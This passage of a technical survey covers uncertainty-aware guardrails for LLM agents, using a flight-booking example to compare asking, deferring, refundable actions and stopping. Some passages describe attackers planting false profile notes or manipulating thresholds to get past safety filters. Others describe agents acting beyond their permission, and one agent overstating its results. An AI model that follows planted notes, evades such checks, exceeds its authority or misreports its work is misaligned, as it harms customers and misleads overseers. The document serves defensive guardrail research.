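Wrong answers can reduce a question's value more than missing answers do. If 30% of customers reply that they don't know the city, regardless of which city is right, the destination question loses 30% of its value and is still worth $7. If every customer answers but 10% name the wrong city, a single question is worth nothing, as in the example of the colleague's trip. An agent that doesn't allow for mistaken answers will ask too often and trust the replies too much.

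Users may also tire of questions, which none of these cost formulas captures well. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question. SAGE-Agent penalizes only repetition. REVOIR's word budgets apply to each message separately, so an agent can ask ten short questions without penalty. Suppose we value the customer's annoyance at 50 cents for the first question and $2 for the second. The agent should then ask about the destination and guess the seat, whereas with a flat cost of 50 cents it would ask about both. Dong and colleagues chose a constant cost for simplicity, and note that modeling the mental effort of answering is an unsolved problem. They also warn that questions can draw out sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, and recommend that users always be able to decline to answer.

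## How a runtime guardrail uses the two kinds of uncertainty

Calculating the value of a question helps an agent decide whether to ask it, but an agent in doubt can also buy a ticket that it can cancel, hand the booking to a human, or stop. A runtime guardrail has to choose among these options before the agent does something it can't undo.

### The guardrail as a loop

For each action with consequences outside the conversation, a guardrail could work as follows:

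1. Hold the proposed action and estimate the chance that it is wrong.
2. Estimate how much of that risk a question or a lookup would remove.
3. Find out how much a wrong action would cost and whether anyone could reverse it.
4. Compare the expected costs of proceeding, asking the user, looking something up, limiting the damage, deferring to a human or another system, and stopping.
5. Take the cheapest option. If it brings in new information, return to step 1 with new estimates.

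Suppose a wrong booking costs 100, asking a question costs 5, and a refundable fare costs 10 more than an ordinary one. A refund cancels the whole loss. The guardrail correctly estimates a 20% risk that the proposed booking is wrong. The table gives the expected cost of each option.

| Option | A question removes the risk | A question removes none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Book now | 20 | 20 |
| Ask, then book | 5 | 25 |
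| Buy the refundable fare | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an agent is booking two flights for a customer, each with a risk score of 20%. For the first, the agent doesn't know which Portland she means. Asking her would remove the risk, so the guardrail should have the agent ask. For the second, her client may still move the meeting she is flying to. Asking her wouldn't reduce the risk because she doesn't know either, so the guardrail should have the agent buy a refundable fare. A rule that uses only the risk score would treat both bookings the same way.

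Adding more thresholds to the score doesn't solve this. Asking about the city is better than booking once the risk exceeds 5%. For the unconfirmed meeting, the guardrail should let the agent book until the risk reaches 10%, when the refundable fare becomes cheaper on average. At a risk of 8%, the guardrail should ask about the city but not about the meeting.

Many questions remove the risk only some of the time. Suppose the customer has a 60% chance of knowing the answer, and the risk stays at 20% if she doesn't. Asking and then booking an ordinary fare regardless of her answer costs 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 13, which is worse than buying the refundable fare immediately. The cheapest plan is to ask, then buy the refundable fare only if she doesn't know, which costs 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9. A guardrail that doesn't consider what it can do after the answer would miss this plan.

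### When one threshold is enough

A single threshold is the right rule if the agent can only act or stop, and stopping carries a fixed penalty. Lin and colleagues trace this result to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. If the penalty for stopping is 8, the guardrail should stop the agent whenever the risk of a wrong booking exceeds 8%. The source of the risk doesn't matter because the penalty for stopping is the same in every case.

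This changes when a human can take over, because the benefit then depends on how well the human would do. Research on "learning to defer" compares the system's expected loss with the human's expected loss plus the cost of involving them. Suppose involving a staff member costs 6 and, with access to the customer's past correspondence, they pick the wrong Portland only 1% of the time. Deferring then has an expected total of 7, compared with 20 for letting the agent book. The staff member knows no more than the agent about the unconfirmed meeting, so deferring that booking only adds 6 to the agent's expected loss of 20, for a total of 26.

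Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Mozannar and Sontag that common training objectives based on confidence scores may fail to find the best combination of a predictor and a rule for when to defer, even with unlimited data.

### From an answer to a search to a human

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) describes UALA, an early agent with a fixed sequence of responses to uncertainty. In tests on question answering, the model first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches Wikipedia or Google and answers again. If it is still too uncertain, it asks a human.

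To set the threshold, Han and colleagues collected questions that the model had answered correctly and measured its uncertainty about each answer. In their main tests, they set the threshold so that 90% of these answers had uncertainty below it. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, with the number of tool calls in brackets. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, and ReAct could search on every question.

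| Dataset | From memory | ReAct | UALA | UALA with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34.8% | 32.0% (2,114) | 38.2% (403) | 41.4% |
| StrategyQA | 57.6% | 55.5% (709) | 65.5% (134) | 67.5% |
| MMLU | 69.0% | 55.8% (1,824) | 69.8% (662) | 75.8% |

UALA was more accurate than ReAct and made far fewer tool calls. But on HotpotQA and MMLU, taking the most common of several answers the model gave from memory worked slightly better than UALA and required no searches.

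Reference answers stood in for the human in the last column, so every request for help produced a right answer. Even so, 58.6% of the final answers on HotpotQA did not match the reference. Exact matching rejects some right answers because of their wording, but the small improvement suggests that few wrong answers reached the human. This may be because the threshold Han and colleagues set limits how often a right answer triggers a search, but not how many wrong answers get through.

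Searching could also lower accuracy. With LLaMA2-70B on MMLU, UALA's accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 64.7% when the model answered from memory. Using the model's original answer whenever a search ended without an answer raised UALA's accuracy to 69.8%.

UALA uses one score for every kind of uncertainty and always searches before it asks the user. It would waste a search on the Portland booking, because the web has no record of which city this customer wants.

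### Reconsidering when confidence is low

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) treats randomness in the agent's environment as irreducible uncertainty, and gaps in the agent's reasoning or knowledge as reducible uncertainty. However, the paper's method, AUQ, responds to a single number.

At each step, the agent writes an action, its confidence from 0 to 1, and an explanation of its doubts, all of which stay in its memory. If the confidence reaches a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it reconsiders three times in parallel, with an instruction to address the doubts it described. Each candidate action's score is the total confidence of the attempts that chose it, divided by three.

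Suppose the agent chooses to ask the customer in two attempts, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and to book in a third, with a confidence of 0.95. Asking scores 0.57 and booking 0.32, so the agent prefers to ask. Because 0.57 is still below the threshold, an agent working with a shortened memory would load its full record and reconsider again.

On ALFWorld, AUQ raised the success rate from ReAct's 63.6% to 74.3%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it raised the rate from 29.3% to 42.9%. A baseline that only sampled several answers and compared them achieved more than half of each improvement, reaching 69.5% and 37.1%. Keeping the confidence and explanations in memory, without reconsidering, gave 65.7% and 31.4%.

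Reconsidering also made the agent more confident, often more so in failed runs than in successful ones. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues call this the "Delusion Gap". A guardrail that uses the confidence reported afterward could therefore release the actions it should hold.

The explanation could help distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, since the agent might write that it doesn't know the city or that the meeting isn't confirmed, but the threshold doesn't use it. Low confidence about the meeting date leads to three rounds of reconsideration that can't establish the date. The agent might happen to choose a refundable fare while reconsidering, but AUQ doesn't compare its cost with that of the alternatives.

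### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

KnowNo, a 2023 robotics method by Ren and colleagues, sets a threshold that comes with a guarantee. The robot asks for help when too many plans remain plausible for it to choose alone. It identifies the plausible plans with conformal prediction, the technique Chan and colleagues used to choose questions.

In a standard version, a developer collects 99 past requests for which the right plan is known. For each one, the developer records one minus the probability the model assigned to the right plan. The cutoff is the 90th smallest of these numbers. If it is 0.85, the robot keeps every plan with a probability of at least 0.15. A booking agent using this rule would ask about the city if the probabilities were 60/40, because both cities pass, but would book Oregon if they were 90/10.

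If the new request comes from the same mix as the old ones, its number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the cutoff, in which case the right plan is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities lead to larger sets and more requests for help.

The guarantee holds on average over requests. If the set always contains the right plan for the easiest 80% of requests but only half the time for the rest, the average is still 90%. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the right plan will succeed, or whether the person who answers will know which plan is right. A change in the kinds of requests can invalidate the guarantee.

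The guarantee is weaker for tasks with several steps. Suppose the set omits the right action at most 1% of the time at each of 20 steps. Lin and colleagues point out that, without a model of how the steps depend on one another, the best general limit on the risk of at least one omission is the sum of the error rates, which is 20% here. The limit would be about 18% if the errors were independent and 1% if they always occurred together. At 10% per step, the sum reaches 100% after ten steps and no longer guarantees anything.

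Even this sum assumes that the 1% holds at each step. Later steps depend on what the agent did earlier, including whether it asked for help, so they may not resemble the situations in the calibration data. Lowering the cutoff so that the agent asks less often changes the later steps again. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Kotte that accounts for this dependence by calibrating all the stages of a pipeline together, which gives a joint guarantee. The method needs calibration data that represent the whole pipeline.

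If a guardrail checks for trouble after every step, a test with a 5% false alarm rate per check will raise false alarms in more than 5% of runs. A statistical method called an e-process avoids this by keeping a running score of the evidence that something is wrong. The score starts at 1, never falls below zero, and is not expected to grow as long as nothing is wrong. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so a guardrail that raises an alarm only at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often it checks. Lin and colleagues consider it an open problem to construct such a test for an agent whose own actions produce the evidence.

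Conformal prediction does not separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty either. The prediction set can contain two equally good flights, or two meeting dates that the customer can't choose between. The rule makes the agent ask for help in both cases, although help is of little use in either.

### Handing over to a stronger model

Several recent methods defer to a stronger model instead of a human. ReDAct, which Piatrashyn and colleagues proposed in 2026, lets the stronger model choose the next action when the original agent is uncertain. This can help with a difficult decision, but the stronger model has no more information about what the customer wants unless it gets it from her or from the record.

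*LEASH* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. When a weaker agent's uncertainty is high, it hands over to a stronger agent and continues to monitor the task as a "shadow observer". The strong agent's internal computations are inaccessible and its stated confidence is often unreliable, so LEASH uses the weak agent's uncertainty about the situation instead. If that uncertainty is above a threshold, the guardrail discards the strong agent's pending action and prompts it to reassess its progress with more reasoning effort.

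LEASH limits these interruptions to six per task and ends them once two have changed the strong agent's action. It assumes that situations where the weak agent is uncertain are, on average, harder for the strong agent too. The weak agent may still stop a correct action it doesn't understand, or let through a mistake both models would make.

Lin and colleagues explain that a handover can help most before an agent commits to an irreversible action. Waiting longer may show that the agent doesn't need help, but the agent may take that action in the meantime.

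### Intervention advantage

These methods mostly ask whether the agent is likely to fail. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that a guardrail should ask whether stepping in would improve the expected result. They call the improvement the intervention advantage:

advantage of i at h = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h)

Here h is the history so far, and Qᵢ(h) is the expected value of the outcome after intervention i, including the cost of i. In the booking example, the value is the negative of the expected cost. Asking about the city has an advantage of −5 − (−20) = 15, and asking about the unconfirmed meeting has an advantage of −25 − (−20) = −5. The refundable fare has an advantage of 10 in both cases, even though it removes no uncertainty.

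Zhang, Wan and colleagues also show why better calibration doesn't solve the problem. Recalibration can change a score of 0.8 to 0.6, but if it keeps the scores in the same order, a threshold can select exactly the same groups of runs as before. Two runs that had the same score will still have the same score after recalibration.

One study replayed agents in ALFWorld to a chosen point and then tried three options from the same state: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Most logs can't provide this comparison because they record only the option taken. Among states with a learned failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

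The researchers then trained guardrails that differed only in what they predicted. The table gives each one's regret, the average value lost compared with the best of the three options. The last guardrail used two predictions, so it also needed a slightly different rule.

| Quantity the guardrail learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 |
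| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Value of handing over | 0.094 |
| Values of both continuing and handing over | 0.069 |

A single score can therefore work fairly well if it predicts the effect of the intervention. The advantage of handing over, used alone, did slightly worse than the value of handing over because it doesn't show when to quit. If continuing is worth −1 and handing over is worth −0.5, the advantage of handing over is 0.5, but quitting is better than both because it is worth zero.

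The expert in these tests was nearly ideal. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues limited the expert to two or three steps, only the version that predicted both values still did better than a guardrail based on predicted failure. In a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, the agent could hand over to GPT-5.4. A guardrail trained on the effects of intervention handed over in 35% of tasks, and the agent succeeded in 45%. A guardrail based on predicted failure handed over in 48% of tasks, and the agent succeeded in 37%. The benefit was small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again.

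Learning these values requires an environment that developers can restore to an earlier state, such as a simulated booking system. The guardrail's estimates apply only to the interventions it was trained with, so replacing the human or the stronger model may require new data.

### Interventions that do harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that an accurate warning can still lead to worse results. They trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent will fail, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's record.

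On HotpotQA, neither response improved any of the three agents tested. In each model's best setting, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5%, while GLM-4.7's was unchanged. The critic was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax, with an AUROC of 0.90, but Vasudev and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the agents react to interruptions.

Their explanation takes three numbers. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

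pr − (1 − p)d

so intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time, with r at 12% and d at 56%. The break-even failure rate was 82%, so the formula predicted a modest gain. On all 202 tasks, the best intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot like this before deployment, though with only about five successes in 50 tasks, the estimate of d is rough.

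AUQ had a much better balance of corrected failures to spoiled successes on ALFWorld. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues report that it corrected 14.3% of ReAct's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes, but these figures match the overall improvement of 10.7 points only if they are shares of all tasks. In that case, AUQ corrected about 39% of failures and spoiled about 6% of successes. If these rates stayed the same, then by the same formula AUQ would help any agent that fails more than about one task in eight.

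The difference may depend on what the intervention gives the agent. A warning that failure is likely contains no new facts about the task, and undoing an action only lets the agent try again. AUQ at least gives the agent a specific doubt to address. In the booking example, a warning that a flight to Oregon is probably wrong might make the agent switch to Maine without finding out which city the customer wants.

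### Choosing the run, the step and the response

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effects of intervention in more detail. They took 1,864 runs by two agents on three benchmarks and tried four responses at every step before the last: reflection, criticism from a checker, an action from a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. They continued each attempt to the end of the task, producing about 82,000 continuations.

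On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, uncertainty helped identify failing runs, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but it was a poor guide to when help would work. The most useful signal for choosing the step at which to give advice was the probability the model assigned to its own step being correct. Within failed runs, this signal's median rank correlation with the benefit of advice was only 0.15, and for one of the two agents it was among the worst signals for detecting failure.

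The best step to intervene at also depended on the response. The runs that could be saved were moderately similar across the four responses, but the rankings of steps to intervene at were barely correlated (0.02 to 0.19). Intervening at a random step in a successful AppWorld run lowered the average score with every response, by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues used these results to train VoS, a guardrail that uses 14 uncertainty scores to predict how much an intervention would help at each step. They set its threshold to limit how many successful runs it disturbs. The table compares VoS with their versions of AUQ and ReDAct when all three intervened during the run. It gives success rates, except for WebShop, where the score measures how well the purchase matches the request.

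| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | AUQ | ReDAct | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

AUQ and ReDAct made little difference except for Qwen on ALFWorld. There, intervening in every run also raised the success rate to 69.0%, so their choice of when to intervene contributed little. VoS improved results in every setting, but the gain was only about one point for Qwen on AppWorld. It also needs token probabilities and many trial runs.

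### Which methods separate the two kinds

The table shows what each guardrail estimates before it intervenes.

| Method | What it estimates | Possible responses | Does it separate the two kinds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UALA | Uncertainty of an answer | Search, then ask a human | No |
| AUQ | Stated confidence | Reconsider, then load the full record | In its definitions, but not in its threshold |
| KnowNo | Set of plausible plans | Ask a human | No |
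| ReDAct and *LEASH* | Uncertainty of an action | Use a stronger model | No |
| VoS | Benefit of a correction at each step | Correct the agent once | Only through the measured benefit |
| Zhang, Wan and colleagues | Value of each option | Continue, hand over or quit | Only through the measured value |

VoS and the guardrail of Zhang, Wan and colleagues can learn that help works in some situations and not in others without identifying why. This avoids the dispute over names, but it doesn't tell the agent which question to ask. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Matsnev that uses the distinction. It asks the user when more of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity than from missing knowledge. The value-of-information methods of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues estimate what a question would achieve, but they mainly choose between asking and acting. A guardrail for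 the booking example would also have to consider the refundable fare and the staff member.

A developer can also limit an agent without estimating its uncertainty. Lin and colleagues call this capability gating. The system grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible actions based on how risky they are. For example, an airline could require the customer to approve every nonrefundable purchase.

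If she would always notice the wrong city and each approval costs 5, this rule is wasteful when the risk is only 2%, because booking immediately would cost 2 on average. But if the agent reports a 1% risk when the true risk is 20%, a guardrail that relies on that estimate will let it book at an expected cost of 20, while the fixed rule still costs 5. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest using coarse limits alongside estimates for individual actions, because the limits can contain the worst harm when the estimates are wrong.

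## When low uncertainty does not mean a safe action

A confidence score alone isn't enough for a guardrail to determine whether the score is reliable. The agent may be overconfident or rely on false information, or several agents may share the same mistake. Even an agent that correctly estimates its chances of success can do something it has no permission to do.

### Overconfidence about success

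Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to several files in a software project. A second agent, built on the same model, could read the code but not run it. It estimated the chance of success before the work began and again after seeing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another version of the review, the researchers told it to look for bugs first. Some of the predictions in the table are the actual success rate plus the reported gap.

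| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted on review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

A guardrail that accepted every patch with a predicted success of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failed patches after an ordinary review, and 45% after a search for bugs. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the search lowered confidence in good and bad patches about equally, so recalibrating the original scores would have worked better. With the other two models, the search lowered confidence in bad patches more, but the differences were not statistically significant.

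*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also reports overconfidence, and suggests that an agent tends to justify an action after committing to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's predictions averaged 99% before any work had begun.

A newer model did no better on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because the problems were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model predicted an average 61.7% chance of success, but it solved nine (10.3%). Some of the gap may arise because the model listed only problems it rated highly, which favors those whose difficulty it had underestimated. A guardrail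 with a confidence threshold selects actions in the same way, so an agent may be more overconfident about the actions the guardrail allows than about its actions in general.

The size of the error depends on the model and the task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), three models predicted their success on tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, all the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further. On easy tasks, models can be underconfident. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 stated an average confidence of 89% but answered 97% of the questions correctly. A developer therefore can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from the stated confidence.

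Seeing its own failures doesn't reliably correct a model's overconfidence either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding jobs in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. At the end, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their predictions, so the predictions caused the losses. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did earn more over time, mostly by turning down more jobs. They didn't get much better at recognizing which jobs they could do.

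Confidence also does not become more reliable as an agent works. When Barkan and colleagues questioned agents after every step of 499 software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, much as the agents in the household and trivia tests did late in their runs. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge unfinished work, and the judge's confidence in Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. This fall did not indicate failure, since it was slightly larger on the tasks that succeeded.

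Training can reduce the error. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with a reward for accurate forecasts. If the agent states confidence c, and Y is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails, the basic reward is

1 − (c − Y)²

Under a rule that rewards accurate confidence, an agent with a 30% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.43 if it reports 90% confidence and 0.79 if it reports 30%. Training with this rule in a simulated household reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at its tasks. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A guardrail that decides whether to stop a particular run needs the second ability more.

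Overconfidence also calls for checking an agent's claims against actual results. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, an agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" without comparing the system's score with the baseline's. The system's average score was about 17, and the baseline's was 3,395.

Overconfident scores can still rank tasks usefully. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Step Matters* that agents' confidence in their final answers to difficult search questions predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, no score they tested had an AUROC above 0.60, which they attribute largely to agents switching lines of search. They recommend waiting for the final answer and restarting if confidence is low. A search agent has little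 to undo when it restarts because it has only read web pages. A booking agent could do the same if it planned the whole trip before paying for anything.

### False information can lower measured uncertainty

Suppose an agent thinks a customer is equally likely to mean Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine, and then finds a note in her profile that says she is flying to Oregon. If the agent takes such notes to be right 90% of the time, it now gives Oregon a 90% probability, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. But the note is out of date, or someone has planted it, and she wants Maine. The agent's forecast has therefore become much worse even though its measured uncertainty has fallen. The negative log probability of the true answer, a standard measure of forecast error, rises from log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit to log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits.

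Expected information gain does not protect against this, because the agent calculates it from its own assumption about how reliable the notes are. The gating rule would also count the lookup as progress.

An agent can be confident and wrong even when nobody has planted anything to mislead it. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, the reviewing agent estimated a 45% chance that a planned change to a web browser would succeed, because the coding agent might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing the finished patch, which looked plausible, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after seeing the patch, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

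More lookups also don't guarantee a better answer. Sánchez had six models answer 41 questions from a collection of invented financial documents. When the models had access to the whole collection instead of only the relevant documents, they made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls, and their accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The added documents were irrelevant rather than deceptive, so the test doesn't measure how well agents resist an attack. An audit also found that some of the study's conclusions depend on its automatic grader.

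Deliberate deception is harder to defend against because the deceiver can adapt to the guardrail. Oh and colleagues warn that attackers could steer an agent toward its blind spots or manipulate uncertainty thresholds to get past a safety filter. They recommend restricting access to signals that would help an attacker, testing the system with simulated attacks, and monitoring for abuse. Hiding the threshold is only a partial defense, because an attacker who makes the agent confident enough will get past the filter without knowing the threshold.

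Another defense is to explicitly estimate how much to trust each source, as Oh and colleagues suggest. If the agent gives the profile note a 60% chance of being genuine and assumes that a false note would carry no information, its belief in Oregon is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The entropy is then 0.83 bits, so asking the customer still looks worthwhile.

If the agent has no good basis for the 60%, it can use imprecise probability, one of the formalisms they mention, which replaces a single number with a range. The probability of Oregon would run from 50% if the note is worthless to 90% if it is genuine, and a cautious guardrail would use 50%. If the note might be deliberately misleading, the range would extend below 50%. Oh and colleagues do not test any of these ideas. The trust figures also have to come from outside the model, for example from a source's past accuracy. Lin and colleagues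 point out that a model cannot use introspection to estimate the uncertainty that comes from external tools and environments.

Someone also has to be able to check where a belief came from. Sánchez proposes a "receipt" for every claim, a link to the specific evidence behind it. A receipt would show the customer or a staff member that "Oregon" came from an old profile note, not her message, though it wouldn't show whether the note was true. Before an expensive purchase, the guardrail can confirm the city with her through a channel that whoever wrote the note can't alter. Uncertainty estimates can still help detect conflicts between sources. If she mentions Maine but her profile lists Oregon, the agent should become less sure, which is a good reason to ask her.

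### Agreement can come from a shared error

A model that always takes "Portland" to mean the one in Oregon will give consistent answers however often the guardrail repeats the question. Suppose a model misinterprets one request in ten and gives the same wrong answer every time. On the other requests, each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. A single answer is then wrong 14.5% of the time, the majority of three answers 10.7%, and the majority of eleven 10.0%, and further samples can't reduce the error below 10%.

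Disagreement would even be a misleading warning here. A guardrail that sampled ten answers and stopped the agent unless all ten agreed would stop 40% of the requests that the model understands and none of those that it misunderstands. For the requests that the model understands, the majority answer is almost always right.

Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether tasks would succeed before the work began. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Much of the agreement must come from shared optimism, since the models' average forecasts of success ranged from 64% to 99% on tasks that mostly failed. When instructed to look for bugs, the models agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

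Many errors do vary from run to run, so disagreement is still a useful warning. Li and colleagues ran agents eight times on each search question and grouped the final answers by meaning. The entropy across the groups predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 for the two models they tested this way. A guardrail can reasonably run a check when the answers disagree, but unanimous answers are weaker grounds for skipping the check.

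To catch a shared error, a checker needs evidence that the original answers did not use. In another coding task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success because it resembled the surrounding code. The reviewer told to find bugs traced the data through the program, found that a later step would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. Both reviewers used the same model, so the difference came from the search for contrary evidence. Running the program's tests would be a more independent check, because the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. For a booking, the equivalent is to compare the ticket with the customer's original message.

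### Confidence is not permission

A mechanical check also covers only what someone has written down. Khaitan and colleagues verified the proofs with Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Two of the model's answers were correct for the questions as written but exploited missing conditions. In one, the wording allowed a constant to be zero, which left an equation that imposed no real restriction. The researchers did not count these answers as solutions because they did not address the questions the original authors had meant to ask.

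An agent can make a similar mistake when it acts. Suppose the customer has set a limit of $400, and the agent finds a $390 ticket with a tight connection and a $420 ticket without one. It correctly estimates a 20% chance that she would miss the connection, which would cost her $200. The expected loss is $40, so the $420 ticket is better by $10 on average. The agent has no permission to buy it, even though it can be certain that the airline will accept the booking.

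An agent can be uncertain about whether an action will succeed and about whether someone with the right to decide has allowed it. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other. How well the $420 flight suits the customer has no effect on her limit. A guardrail should therefore require enough confidence in success and in permission separately, because a single combined score could let a 99% chance of success make up for doubtful permission.

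Whether asking can reduce uncertainty about permission depends on who has the authority to answer. If the customer set the limit herself, she can resolve the uncertainty in one message. Her reply can also change what is permitted, because she can raise the limit, whereas her opinion about a delay has no effect on the flight. If her employer set the limit, her consent isn't enough, and the agent has to read the travel policy or ask a manager. If the policy clearly forbids the purchase, the agent has nothing left to find out, and asking different people until one agreed would defeat the purpose of the rule.

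Sometimes nobody with authority can reply before the fare expires. The agent may then reasonably make its best guess about which of two permitted flights the customer would prefer. But if it is unsure whether it may buy a ticket at all, it should let the fare expire, unless she has told it in advance what to do in such cases. A reply also authorizes only what the question described. If the agent asks, "Shall I book the Portland flight?" and the customer is thinking of Maine, her "yes" is not permission to book a flight to Oregon. A statement on a web page that she has approved a purchase does not give the agent permission to make it either.

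An agent can cause harm even when an action is permitted and the agent is sure it will succeed. For example, a customer may be entitled to cancel a group reservation, and the agent may be sure that the cancellation will work, but two of the customer's colleagues may already be traveling on those tickets. Canceling would strand them, and the chance of success doesn't reflect this because it measures only how likely the agent is to complete the task.

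Better estimates would not solve this problem and could make some cases worse. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its own failures is more useful to an attacker. They think that overconfidence currently limits several risks from misaligned systems, but that calibration could improve rapidly.

Limits on the agent's authority therefore have to work however confident the agent is. The airline's payment system can reject any charge above $400, even if the agent is sure that the customer would approve. Fixed limits can't cover every harmful action, so making actions reversible also helps. The agent can reserve a seat before paying for it, or list everyone a cancellation would affect and delay the cancellation by an hour. The agent's uncertainty is still useful within those limits. If the agent is only 60% sure that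 the employer's policy allows a $390 fare, it has good reason to ask, even though the payment system would accept the charge.
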